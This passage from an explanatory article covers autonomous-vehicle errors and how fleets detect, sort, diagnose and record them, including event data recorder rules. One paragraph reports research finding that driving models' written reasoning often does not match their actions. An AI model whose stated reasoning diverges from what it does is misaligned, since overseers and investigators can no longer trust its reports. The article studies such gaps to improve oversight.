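Some months later the car meets a closure with sparser cones, and $q$ is only 0.5. It compares 5 with 6 and drives in, as it did before the repair. Its priorities are now right, and the error is in recognition. An engineer who sees only the video might conclude that the repair had failed or that nobody had installed it.

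Making $c$ very large would not solve the problem. At $c=1{,}000$, an estimated 1% chance that the lane is closed counts for $0.01\times 1{,}000=10$, which outweighs the merging truck. One fallen cone beside an open lane could then keep the car in the truck's way. Every such repair trades one kind of error for another, so its tests have to include open lanes that look slightly closed.

A partial repair can also be hard to tell from a useless one. In another invented case, a fleet meets 1,000 closures a month and wrongly enters 2% of them, or 20. A repair eliminates the error at the 70% of closures that resemble the test cases and changes nothing at the other 30%, so the fleet should now make six wrong entries a month. If the company then triples its freeway service, the count rises to 18, even though the repair still works at every closure that resembles the test cases.

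Waymo's summer record may have been misleading for a related reason. The published dates include no entries into closed freeways between 25 June, when freeway driving resumed, and the end of September. If there really were none, the rule of three would put the rate below about one every five weeks. There were eleven in the next 40 days. But the cars may have met few closures at first, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report their return until 29 July.

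The rule of three also assumes that events are independent, and these were not. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The cars share their software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead others. A month without entries may mean only that the fleet hasn't yet encountered a closure that its software mishandles.

Because the entries were clustered, Waymo might have been able to reroute some of the other six cars on 18 May if it had flagged the first entry within a few minutes. Waymo doesn't give the times of the entries, so we can't tell how many it could have prevented, but even a one-day delay in detecting errors like this is too long.

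### Exposure and the injury record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026, TNW reports, or about 13 million miles for each of the 13 spring entries. But that total includes years of driving on city streets, and as with the school buses, the useful figure is the rate per encounter, which nobody has published. Waymo reached 100 million miles only in July 2025, so its cars hit a chain or gate at least once every 6 million miles or so, but how often they hit one when it was in their path is also unknown.

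Waymo points to its overall record, claiming 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones, according to Potter. None of the events in these recalls counts against those percentages, because driving through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't change the injury record. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the autumn events involved no collisions or injuries, and the June filing doesn't mention any in spring.

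A run of 24 harmless entries is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, it is compatible with as many as one entry in eight injuring someone. The true rate is probably much lower, because crews often work behind barriers or some distance away, but 24 cases are too few to show that.

The record does matter when a regulator decides what to do about the fault. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers who would replace them, taking them off the road could cause injuries as well as prevent them. The DMV's order is fairly narrow in this respect because it leaves the city service running, where Waymo has most of its experience. How many injuries the order might cause depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, and the 82% figure doesn't measure that. A lower crash rate also mainly benefits passengers and other road users, whereas workers in a closed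 lane rely on cars staying out of it.

### When limits are better than a repair

Engineers can limit where the cars drive without understanding the fault. They only need to describe the places to avoid, and they can check the logs the same evening to see whether any car went there. Showing that a repair works takes many encounters with the hazard, and until then the company is testing the repair on the public. So when an error could kill someone and the company can tell beforehand where it might occur, a limit is the sounder first response. Waymo responded to the flood this way.

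Limits work less well when nobody can predict the hazard. Waymo can look up a planned ramp closure, but it can't look up when a patrol car will start holding back traffic, and a crew may put out cones somewhere not listed on any schedule. The stated aim of the 6 November update suggests that it was partly an attempt to steer the cars away from closures, but three cars entered closed lanes three days later. When a partial limit fails like this, the remaining option is to stop using freeways altogether, as Waymo eventually did.

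That makes trips longer and moves them to streets with more junctions and pedestrians. For a rare and mild error, these drawbacks may outweigh the benefit. This is a fair argument against suspending a whole service over gate collisions that hurt nobody, but a poor one against avoiding individual gates.

Limits on where the cars drive also prevent Waymo from gathering evidence that they would stay out of closed lanes. Supervised freeway tests can provide some of that evidence if Waymo simulates what would have happened without each takeover near a closure, as it did in Phoenix. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. Those encounters would have to involve many different closures, because repeatedly passing the same row of cones would reveal little about how the cars handle other closures. Potter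 reports that the DMV has given no timeline for reopening the freeways to the cars, and that it first wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

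## Software that finds and sorts failures in recordings

To collect 3,000 encounters with closed freeway lanes, Waymo would first have to find them among its other recordings. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. If that means four million miles at an average of 20 mph, the cars drive for 200,000 hours a week, and 5,000 people would have to work full-time to watch the view from just one camera per car once. Nearly all of it would show a car waiting at a light or following other traffic. So software has to choose what people watch, and an error it misses can stay unnoticed in the archive for years.

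### Choosing which moments to review

Software in the car makes some of the choices about which recordings to keep, before anything reaches the archive. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. The one that needs the least computing is a fixed rule that keeps a recording when some measurement crosses a threshold. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) describes rules that discard routine cruising and keep an interaction as safety-critical only if another vehicle measurably shortens the time to collision. A language model then writes a description of each event. Rules like these find cut-ins, but they would probably miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus, because nothing is about to hit the car.

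Engineers can also describe the kind of scene they want in plain language. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), a language model turns the description into a small program that selects what to record while the car is driving. *SMc2f* (2026) applies the idea to searching archived recordings and warns that language models often write search code with faulty logic or wrong settings. An engineer will notice if the code crashes, but if it runs with a wrong setting, she gets a list that is too short and may take it for complete.

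*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind at Waymo, for rare and difficult scenes to include in a public dataset. Rules, with help from a language model, cut 6,391,012 miles of recordings to 6,888, or about 0.1%. At 20 mph that is about 340 hours, which nine people could watch in a working week. People then reviewed the selection and kept 30% of it.

So most of what the software picked was ordinary driving, which is tolerable at that scale. Xu and colleagues don't report how many rare scenes the software discarded, and finding out would mean watching a large sample of the other 6.38 million miles. A rare scene isn't an error, either. Their published criteria include flooded roads and route changes around construction, both of which a car might handle well, and don't mention stopped school buses. (Waymo may use other criteria when it looks for errors.)

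Software that looks for anything unusual doesn't need a list of hazards, but unusual behaviour is often harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a method for separating harmless oddities from failures that matter to a robot's task, which the closest earlier detector doesn't do. Missed failures worry an auditor more, because a common error isn't unusual and so may not be flagged. Reis and colleagues note that a learned detector's definition of normal comes from its training data and stays the same after deployment. If a fleet drove past every stopped school bus, a detector trained on that fleet's recordings would classify passing the bus as normal.

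Software can also compare how different programs interpret the same scene. In shadow mode, a second version of the driving software runs in the car without controlling it, and the car saves the moments when that version would have acted differently. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares several object detectors and treats wide disagreement as a sign of unreliable perception. The detectors disagreed widely on a rainy night. In another test, with rain and an obstructed view, their average confidence stayed near zero for much of the approach and crossed the required threshold only 11 or 12 metres from the object. Confidence can't be negative, so every detector's confidence must have been near zero. The detectors agreed but were all wrong, so a search for disagreement would have skipped the most dangerous part of the recording.

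### Learned judges of driving quality

None of these methods decides whether the car drove well. Engineers have mostly left that to fixed scoring rules, which penalise a car for leaving its lane even when it does so to get round roadworks. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, try to correct this with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. The model looks at the scene and decides which rules apply. Ordinary code then measures the car's path against them, because such models are poor at judging exact distances. The score is

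$$S=\frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m},$$

where $s_m$ is the car's score on rule $m$, from 0 to 1, $w_m$ is the rule's usual weight, and $g_m$ is the model's estimate of how far the rule applies here. Suppose there are seven rules of equal weight, and a car crosses the centre line to pass a construction site. It scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for everything else. With every $g_m$ at 1, its score is 6/7, or 0.86. If the model sets $g_m$ to 0 for lane keeping, the score rises to 1.

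NVIDIA's researchers collected 33,577 two-second segments of human driving that people had marked as reasonable or not. They kept 1,083 segments for testing, 23% of them unreasonable, and used the rest for training. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable segment picked at random, DriveJudge scores the reasonable one higher 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the fixed rules and 50% for random guessing. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, scored 48.6% and 56.6% without special training, though both companies have since released stronger models. The comparison puts the fixed rules at a disadvantage, because the team deliberately collected moments when human driving had scored badly on them.

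The formula also limits what DriveJudge can find. The model can switch a rule off but can't add one, and the seven rules cover only collisions, time to collision, lane keeping, staying on the road, direction of travel, progress and comfort. A car that drives past a stopped school bus in its own lane scores well on all seven, whatever the values of $g_m$. An engineer could add a rule about school buses, but would first have to think of that case.

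Waymo's Critic flags interesting or problematic scenes in the driving logs of the largest driverless fleet whose operator has described its methods. Waymo trains large "teacher" models to analyse driving, then uses them to train smaller "student" models, because the teachers are too big to run over hundreds of millions of miles. The students search the logs for unsafe and illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo adds feedback from riders and local communities. Engineers can then concentrate on the hardest cases.

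Waymo does not say in either account what share of real errors the Critic catches, what share of its flags are false, what the threshold for a flag is, or how many flagged scenes a person watches. It also does not mention any error that the Critic missed. In its school-bus filing, Waymo credits field monitoring with finding the first known event, without naming the Critic. It would be useful to know whether the Critic flagged the cars that hit gates or drove between cones, and if so, how long it took an engineer to look at the flags.

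### Why most flags can be false

The false-alarm rate matters so much because errors are rare. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to sort dashcam clips of four to six seconds into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. Before training, the models they tried found no collisions. Training on clips in their natural proportions didn't help with collisions, because only about one clip in 50 contained one, so the team had to repeat the collision clips 15 times.

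The test used 198 clips, 66 of each kind. One trained model labelled 62 of the 66 normal clips correctly. It labelled only 36 of the 66 collisions as collisions, but its published rates imply it gave about 113 of the 132 incident clips one of the two incident labels. Either label is enough to send a clip to a reviewer. A fleet's recordings contain a very different mix of clips. Suppose 100 clips in a million show an incident and the model performs as it did in the test.

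| | Test set | Invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with an incident | 132 | 100 |
| Clips of normal driving | 66 | 999,900 |
| Incidents flagged | 113 | 86 |
| Normal clips flagged | 4 | 60,600 |
| Share of flags that are real | 97% | 0.14% |

The model has not become any worse, yet only about one flag in 700 is now real. In general, if a share $p$ of clips contain an incident, and the software flags a share $r$ of incidents and a share $f$ of normal clips, then

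$$P(\text{incident}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

When $p$ is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on how $f$ compares with $pr$. Reviewers would need about 1,000 hours to check every flag at a minute each. Playing all million clips at five seconds each would take 1,400 hours, so the software saves only about 400 hours. Reviewers who see 700 harmless clips for every real failure are also likely to start dismissing real failures.

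For half the flags to be real, the model could flag at most about one in 12,000 normal clips. A test with 66 normal clips is far too small to show that. Even with no false alarms, the rule of three would only put the rate below 4.5%. Showing the lower rate would take about 35,000 normal clips without a false alarm. The normal clips also came from the same videos as the incidents, so the false-alarm rate in everyday traffic could be higher or lower than 6%. Another model that Bhat and colleagues trained flagged about 3% of normal clips, but at that rate nearly all of a fleet's flags would still be false.

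An operator can reduce the number of false flags by running a slower, more thorough program over the flagged clips. If that program also wrongly flagged 6% of the normal clips it checked, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first program's, the 60,600 false flags would shrink to about 3,700. But two programs trained on similar data are likely to make mistakes on the same reflections and shadows. Using less computation for the first pass also reduces accuracy. When Bhat and colleagues gave their model one frame a second instead of 30, its accuracy dropped from 76% to 41%, because many incidents are visible for less than half a second.

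False alarms are less of a problem when failures are common, as they still are for many robot arms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes software that looks for signs of failure in a robot policy's internal activity. It raised false alarms in 5% of successful attempts in some simulated tasks and 13% on a physical robot. If a robot fails 200 of 1,000 attempts and the software catches 80% of those failures, it raises 160 correct alarms and, at the 13% rate, 104 false ones, which a reviewer could manage. The physical robot figures are rough because the software had at most 14 failures per task to learn from.

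### Sorting known failures into kinds

After an operator collects failures, reviewers need to know which ones share a cause, since 200 collisions might come from four faults or 40. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) automated this grouping in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, without giving the software any categories in advance.

Their program first selects a few frames from each recording, because a vision-language model can take in only so many. It starts at the moment of failure, which somebody has already marked. A program called CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike they are. Moving backwards from the last frame it kept, $i_m$, the program skips to the nearest earlier frame that looks different enough:

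$$i_{m+1}=\max\{\,j<i_m : \text{sim}(j,i_m)<\tau\,\}.$$

It does the same going forwards. A long stretch of empty corridor may yield one frame, while the moment a pot slips from a gripper may yield several.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, then uses the frames to write an explanation of what happened and why. A language model groups these explanations and gives each group a name, a description and keywords. The groups depend on how the request is worded, so the team has the model reword the request several times, group the explanations from scratch each time and merge the results. Finally, the model assigns each failure to the groups that fit best, or sets it aside if none fits.

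The team checked these steps against experts' explanations on robot kitchen tasks, using 100 simulated failures and 30 on a real arm. Another language model judged that the explanations agreed in 76% of the simulated cases and 56.7% of the real ones. The second figure is 17 of 30 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 37% to 75%. Choosing frames by content helped, since agreement with frames taken at fixed intervals was no higher than 69% in simulation and 43% on the real arm.

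The finished groups covered all eight of the experts' categories, again based on a language model's scores for how well the names and descriptions matched. A single round of grouping had covered 90% on average. But a list of categories can be good even if the model explains some failures wrongly. If it wrongly attributes one failure to a bad grasp but is right about ten others, "bad grasp" still belongs on the list. The assignment of individual failures to groups scored 85.5% on a version of the F1 measure, compared with 32.4% for a simpler method that matched texts by similarity.

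Human reviewers don't always agree on how a run failed either. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers of failed robot runs agreed on the main point of failure in 26 of 30 cases (87%). When three reviewers chose from finer categories, they were unanimous in 24 of 30 (80%). The comparison is rough, because those runs were different from the ones in the kitchen set and the reviewers could also see the simulator's record of every object's position. Still, these figures suggest that 76% is fairly close to human consistency and 57% is not.

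The method needs recordings that a person or another program has already identified as failures. It can't find the Waymo car that passed a school bus without touching anything unless someone has included that recording among the failures. *F4R* (2026) describes a system for robots that learn from their own failures, and it also identifies the failures first. A checker written for the particular task separates successes from failures, and the system diagnoses only the failures. The output format for the diagnosis fixes the answer to "did this succeed?" as no, so a successful run that reached this step by mistake would get a diagnosis too.

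### What sorting the failures improved

Gupta and colleagues also sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses. The groups, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, resembled an existing classification of crashes by American traffic researchers. The videos came from human-driven cars because no public collection of driverless failures was available. The result is good evidence that the method can rediscover the usual ways people crash, but little evidence of whether it would recognise a fault specific to software.

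The team then gave the list of groups to a vision-language model to help it predict failures in new videos. On driving videos like those already sorted, the list raised the F1 score from 54.1% to 71.4%, and warnings came an average of 0.61 seconds before the failure. At 30 mph, a car covers about eight metres in that time. Hard braking would slow it to roughly 19 mph if the brakes responded at once, which could make an injury less severe but would rarely prevent the crash. For an indoor robot, the average warning time was 1.21 seconds. A detector trained on that robot's collisions did about as well in the same building, but in a different building its F1 score fell to 22.4%, compared with 50% for the model with the list.

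The most convincing result is that sorting the failures helped the researchers reduce them. The indoor robot steered by camera through a simulated copy of offices at Stanford, and the program sorted its collisions into groups such as thin protruding objects, blank walls and gaps that were too narrow. The researchers collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with those features and retrained the policy, which cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%. Adding the same number of samples from all over the building cut it only to 34%.

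This also answers an objection to sorting only the failures. If 40% of collisions happen beside blank walls, that doesn't suggest the walls are a cause when 40% of all trips also pass blank walls. A program that never sees the successful trips can't compare the two figures. Here the groups led to a prediction that more practice in those places would help more than practice elsewhere, and it did. However, both the failures and the repair were in a simulator, the team doesn't say how many runs the percentages are based on, and 18% is still a high failure rate for an office robot.

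### Looking for the cause of a single incident

Engineers can learn from a group such as "blank walls" where a robot fails, but they also need to know which part of the software to change. Seegers and colleagues tested a system for this on Volvo's driverless haul trucks, which work in mines and quarries. An investigation of these trucks often starts with a short ticket, in which someone may report only that a truck stopped unexpectedly and give a time that is several minutes off. The ticket comes with several gigabytes of recorded signals and messages, and sometimes with the writer's theory about the cause, which may be wrong.

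The system first separates any theory in the ticket from the description of what happened. Ordinary search programs then locate the last normal moment and the first error in the logs, and statistical filters pick out the relevant signals. A language model condenses these into a timeline. Four copies of a language model analyse the timeline separately, each with different instructions. For example, one builds a tree of possible causes, and another traces messages through the program code. If the ticket contained a theory, a fifth copy looks for evidence for and against it. The system then merges matching explanations and ranks an explanation higher if several copies reached it independently.

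The researchers tried this on 12 past incidents with known causes, using the software as it was just before each fix. For comparison, they gave a single agent the same language model and tools.

| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file among the top three explanations | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The difference could easily be due to luck. The larger system found the file in three cases where the single agent didn't, and the reverse happened in one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the larger system would occur about 31% of the time. Both systems cost little compared with a day of an engineer's time.

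Two engineers from the driving-software team then compared the larger system's explanations with the real fixes. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine of the 12 cases, and the other did so in four. In three cases the system identified code that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of the failure. They found the timelines more dependable. Both thought the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight cases, including two where they had rejected every explanation.

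One incident shows why the reporter's theory should be withheld from some analysts. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed that the truck briefly exceeded the limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations built on that theory. In fact, the truck checked for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so going slightly too fast had turned off the check and kept the truck from detecting the edge. In the larger system, an analyst that had never seen the reporter's theory found this cause, but the system ranked it third because no other analyst had reached the same answer. Discarding such theories would also be a mistake, since in another case the only analyst to find the correct cause had started from the reporter's theory.

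### Explanations that sound right

A wrong explanation can do more damage than none, because engineers who believe it will repair the wrong thing and stop looking for the real cause. Gupta and colleagues warn that vision-language models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations, which can be hard to spot. One of their automatic measures converts each explanation and the expert's into lists of numbers and compares the two. This measure can miss errors, because an explanation can mention the right robot, pot and shelf and still get the cause wrong. On the real robot arm, a smaller model, Cosmos-Reason1, scored higher than Gemini on this measure, but its explanations agreed with the experts' in only 13% of cases, compared with 57% for Gemini.

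*Skeptic* (2026) shows the effect of such a mistake. An AI agent reviewed a robot's failed attempts in order to improve its skills. In one, the hand stopped short of a bowl and closed on air, and the agent concluded that the bowl couldn't be grasped. That conclusion fit what happened, but it would lead the robot to give up. When the researchers added a log of what each action had done, the agent proposed approaching the bowl from another direction, and success in new trials rose from 0% to 45%. The agent had misjudged a basket task in the same way, and there the log raised success from 0% to 98%.

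Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they act, but their actions often don't fully match it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compares what models write with what they do. Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths of all the models tested, acted in full agreement with its written reasoning in only 14% of scenarios. General-purpose models did so in 30% to 39%. So if a log contains "slowing for the bus", an investigator should check the car's speed before believing it. A record of which branch of the program ran is much better evidence than reasoning that a model wrote while driving.

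The best way to check an explanation is to test one of its predictions on data that nobody has looked at yet. If glare from a low sun made a car fail to detect a barrier, the car should fail more often at dusk than at noon. Engineers can check this in the archive, provided that it includes the barriers the car avoided. They can also remove the glare in a replay, as ROCAS does with suspected causes, and see whether the error disappears. Agreement between several models is weaker support. The models may all make the same mistake, and in the Volvo trial the scores behind the ranking had almost no correlation (0.02) with the engineers' verdicts across incidents.

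Some causes are missing from the input, so none of these models can explain them. The filters in the Volvo system pick out departures from expected behaviour. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that the timeline can therefore omit a message that never arrived or a value that was wrong but within its usual range. The system also uses only one truck's recording, so analysts learn of evidence on another vehicle at the site only if somebody mentioned it in the ticket.

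## Data recorders in cars and robots

Analysts can review only what a machine recorded. An ordinary car stores a few seconds of data around a crash, a driverless fleet can store far more, and a robot stores whatever its developer chose to log. Recent rules set minimum requirements for some of these records, but they focus mainly on crashes.

### What a later reviewer needs

A reviewer needs both the sensor data and the machine's interpretation of them. The stored classifications from the Tempe crash revealed that Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, which a video could not have shown. In San Francisco, Cruise's software wrongly registered a side impact, and investigators needed the camera images to discover the error.

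Knowing which actions the software rejected, and why, also helps explain a decision. In the toy version of Waymo's closed-lane problem, an engineer could use a log of the probability and the penalties that the car compared to tell whether to repair its recognition or its priorities.

The log should include the version of the driving software, because two versions are often on the road at the same time during an update. It should also include what people did. If the log left out the remote worker's answer of "No", the Waymo car that passed a school bus in January 2026 would seem to have changed its decision for no reason.

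All these entries need a common clock. At 30 mph a car covers 6.7 metres in half a second, so a camera clock that is half a second off puts a pedestrian in the wrong place. Cruise's car started to pull over a twentieth of a second after it stopped. If the clocks recording those two events were a tenth of a second apart, a reviewer could get their order wrong.

### The crash record of an ordinary car

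An event data recorder keeps a constantly updated temporary record of the car's speed, braking and similar signals, and saves a permanent copy when a crash triggers it. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety cites an estimate that more than 99% of vehicles in the United States have one. American rules have long required five seconds of pre-crash data, at two readings a second. NHTSA found that these data often miss the critical manoeuvre in crashes at junctions or where a car leaves the road, so in 2024 it decided to require 20 seconds at ten readings a second.

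NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) has since given carmakers more time. It requires the longer record in a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. Cars built with the old recorder will keep producing five-second records for as long as people drive them.

The new record needs very little extra memory. It holds 200 readings of each signal instead of 10, so 50 signals of two bytes each would take up 20 kilobytes instead of one. The suppliers' stronger objection is that a crash can cut off the battery before the recorder has finished saving its permanent copy, so a longer record may need larger capacitors, a new circuit board and perhaps new crash tests. Advocates replied that the change needs little more than software and a small amount of memory. The rule applies only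 to cars that have a recorder, and the carmakers' association warned that the original 2027 deadline might lead manufacturers to disable their recorders.

Even 20 seconds of speed and braking data would explain little about the Tempe crash, since it would show only that the car barely slowed down. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025) argues that existing recorder standards lack the detailed design requirements that automated driving needs.

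### Recorders for automated driving

The United Nations has defined a separate device for this, the data storage system for automated driving. It is part of UN Regulation No. 185, which governments adopted in June 2026. The regulation covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. These vehicles must have the device so that safety-relevant data is available for oversight, according to UN News (2026).

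The UN's earlier guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, divides the record into two parts. One lists events with their times, such as when the system switches on or off or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. The other is a series of readings around a trigger such as a collision, including the car's motion and sensor information. A correction to the draft regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), makes camera images compulsory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

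China's mandatory standard took effect on 1 January 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) describes two types of recorder. Type I saves data around events, while Type II records continuously while the automated driving system is active. Cars and light vans may have either, but larger buses and lorries must have Type II. The Chinese durations and sampling rates below come from the consultation draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Intelligent and connected vehicle*.

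| Recorder | What triggers a permanent record | Period | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| American event data recorder, old rule | A crash | 5 s before | 2 |
| American event data recorder, new rule | A crash | 20 s before | 10 |
| UN automated-driving recorder, images only | A collision or other trigger | 7 s before to 7 s after | – |
| Chinese Type I, draft | A crash, or a braking request above 5 m/s² | 15 s before to 5 s after | 50 for acceleration, 10 for speed and nearby objects, 4 for images |
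| Chinese Type II, draft | None needed | At least the last 8 hours of automated driving | Same as Type I |
| Full fleet log | The operator decides | The operator decides | The operator decides |

The Chinese draft goes well beyond a crash record by requiring the recorder to store the type, position and relative speed of at least nine nearby objects, if there are that many, and the steering and braking that the software requested. A record of how the software classified Herzberg, stored ten times a second, would have given investigators in Tempe most of the evidence they needed.

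The draft doesn't require recording rejected actions or any object class except the most probable one, and it has no field for a remote worker's answer. The only software version it requires is the recorder's, so an auditor comparing two releases of the driving software would have to get their version numbers elsewhere.

How long a recorder keeps recording after the trigger also matters. The Cruise car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit the woman. The UN's seven seconds of images would have shown most of the dragging but not the end, and China's five seconds would have ended while the car was still moving. The longer recording required in the US covers only the time before a crash.

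### Events that never trigger the recorder

A car can hit a pedestrian without triggering an ordinary recorder. The American trigger is a change in the car's speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the deployment of an airbag or similar restraint. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 40 km/h and carries them along, the impact slows it by only about

$$\frac{70}{2{,}000+70}\times 40\approx 1.4\ \text{km/h}.$$

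Hard braking at the same moment would add roughly 4 km/h, which is still not enough. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would change the UN's rules for ordinary recorders so that they also save data when the car's automatic emergency braking system commands braking.

China's Type I recorder already has a trigger of this kind. Like other triggers that depend on the car's own reaction, it can miss dangers the car doesn't react to. If Herzberg had jumped clear at the last moment, a recorder that saves data only when the car requests hard braking would probably have saved nothing, leaving Uber without its best warning.

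In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a recording trigger based on time to collision (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs). Such a trigger could catch cases where a car comes too close to someone without braking, for example because its software misjudged a pedestrian's path. But if the car calculates time to collision from the objects it has detected, a person it failed to detect would not set off the trigger.

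More sensitive triggers can cause older records to be overwritten sooner. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the international carmakers' association and the European suppliers' association, objects that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for a recorder meant to preserve data for several months. The Chinese draft requires room for only five crashes and near misses in total. It lets near misses overwrite each other, but not crash data. If a car brakes hard once a day and has room for just five events, Saturday's near miss overwrites Monday's.

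A Type II recorder needs no trigger, but reviewers have to retrieve the data before it is overwritten. A taxi that drives itself for eight hours a day could overwrite a whole day's record by the following evening. Austin's school district took weeks to look at its bus-camera footage, and by then the cars' own records of those events would have been overwritten.

Operators could also save some recordings at random, which would catch errors whether or not the car detected anything. Suppose a fleet wrongly passes 20 stopped school buses and never triggers a recording. If the operator saves a random 1% of its driving, it has an 18% chance of saving at least one of the 20 errors. At 10%, the chance is 88%. Random saving is therefore useful for repeated errors, but it would probably have missed a single event like the San Francisco dragging.

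*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the UN recorder's data as serving both to investigate incidents and to monitor safety performance. A record that starts with a collision is much better suited to investigating incidents. To monitor performance, an operator also needs records of ordinary encounters so that it can calculate how often the car gets them wrong.

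### The cost of keeping everything

CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that rules requiring excessive data retention would needlessly raise cloud storage costs. The size of the increase depends on which data the fleet's operator keeps. The figures below assume 200,000 hours of driving a week, as in the earlier estimate for Waymo, and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month. The data rates are invented but plausible.

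| What the fleet keeps | Data per second | One week of driving | Monthly cost of storing that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects, decisions and speed | 10 kB | 7.2 terabytes | $144 |
| The same, with a few small images per second | 400 kB | 288 terabytes | $5,760 |
| Raw data from every sensor | 1 GB | 720,000 terabytes | $14.4 million |

CLEPA's objection is strong against storing all the raw data but weak against storing the software's interpretation and decisions. An operator could easily keep the compact log for a year and the small images for a few months. But the compact log leaves out anything the software failed to detect. If the software missed a pedestrian, only sensor data can show that she was there. So it makes sense to also keep raw data around triggers and from some randomly chosen trips.

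Privacy is a better reason for restraint. Cameras on a driverless car film people who never agreed to it, and a year of location records can reveal where a passenger lives, worships or sees a doctor. One commenter on the American rule asked for clear limits on third parties' access. A group from the engineers' association IEEE worried that somebody could plug into a car after a crash and copy or delete the data. It proposed encrypted digital keys that would keep the record available to the car's owner.

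Storing descriptions of objects instead of images protects bystanders, because "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" doesn't identify anyone. Blurring faces also helps, but it can destroy evidence such as Herzberg's glance towards the car just before the Tempe crash. Operators could delete routine images early and restrict access to the rest, but they would need to pause deletion as soon as someone reports an incident.

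### A crash file that Tesla said it didn't have

Investigators may also fail to get a recording that exists. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The Tesla was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system rather than an automated driving system. The resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, became partly a dispute about whether Tesla had the car's data.

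According to evidence in the case, the car sent a file with video and other crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find such a file. In 2024 the plaintiffs' experts copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and recovered traces of the file, including evidence of the upload. Tesla then found the file on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, while its lawyers told the jury that the company had made a mistake and hadn't realised the file was there.

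In August 2025 the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and left the company owing about $243 million in damages, $200 million of it punitive. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. An appeal could change what Tesla has to pay, but the people asking for the data still waited five years to get it.

The trigger and the upload both worked in this case, so a longer or more detailed recording would not have helped. It might have helped if the car had kept the file's name and upload time where its owner could read them. Tesla would then have known what to look for, and the plaintiffs could have proved early on that the file existed.

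Rules can also help outsiders get the data. The Chinese draft requires either a standard extraction method or one that third parties can use independently, with a public manual. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes September 2026 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court that lets courts order manufacturers and operators to hand over true and complete event records when the courts need them to establish the cause of a crash. Such an order would still not produce the records if the company searched for them in the wrong place, as Tesla said it had.

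### A black box for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They call it ethical because its purpose is accountability. They argue that without such a record, investigators may be unable to find out why a robot caused an accident, and the public will have little reason to trust robots.

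Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues later tried out the idea with mock accidents. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders about the room. The robot should have called for help but didn't. Volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators have the robot's record as well as the witnesses' accounts.

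The scenario is a good choice because witnesses can report only that no call came. The robot may have failed to detect the fall, or it may have detected the fall but lost its internet connection. These faults need different repairs, and an investigator can tell which one occurred only if the robot stored both what it detected and what it tried to do.

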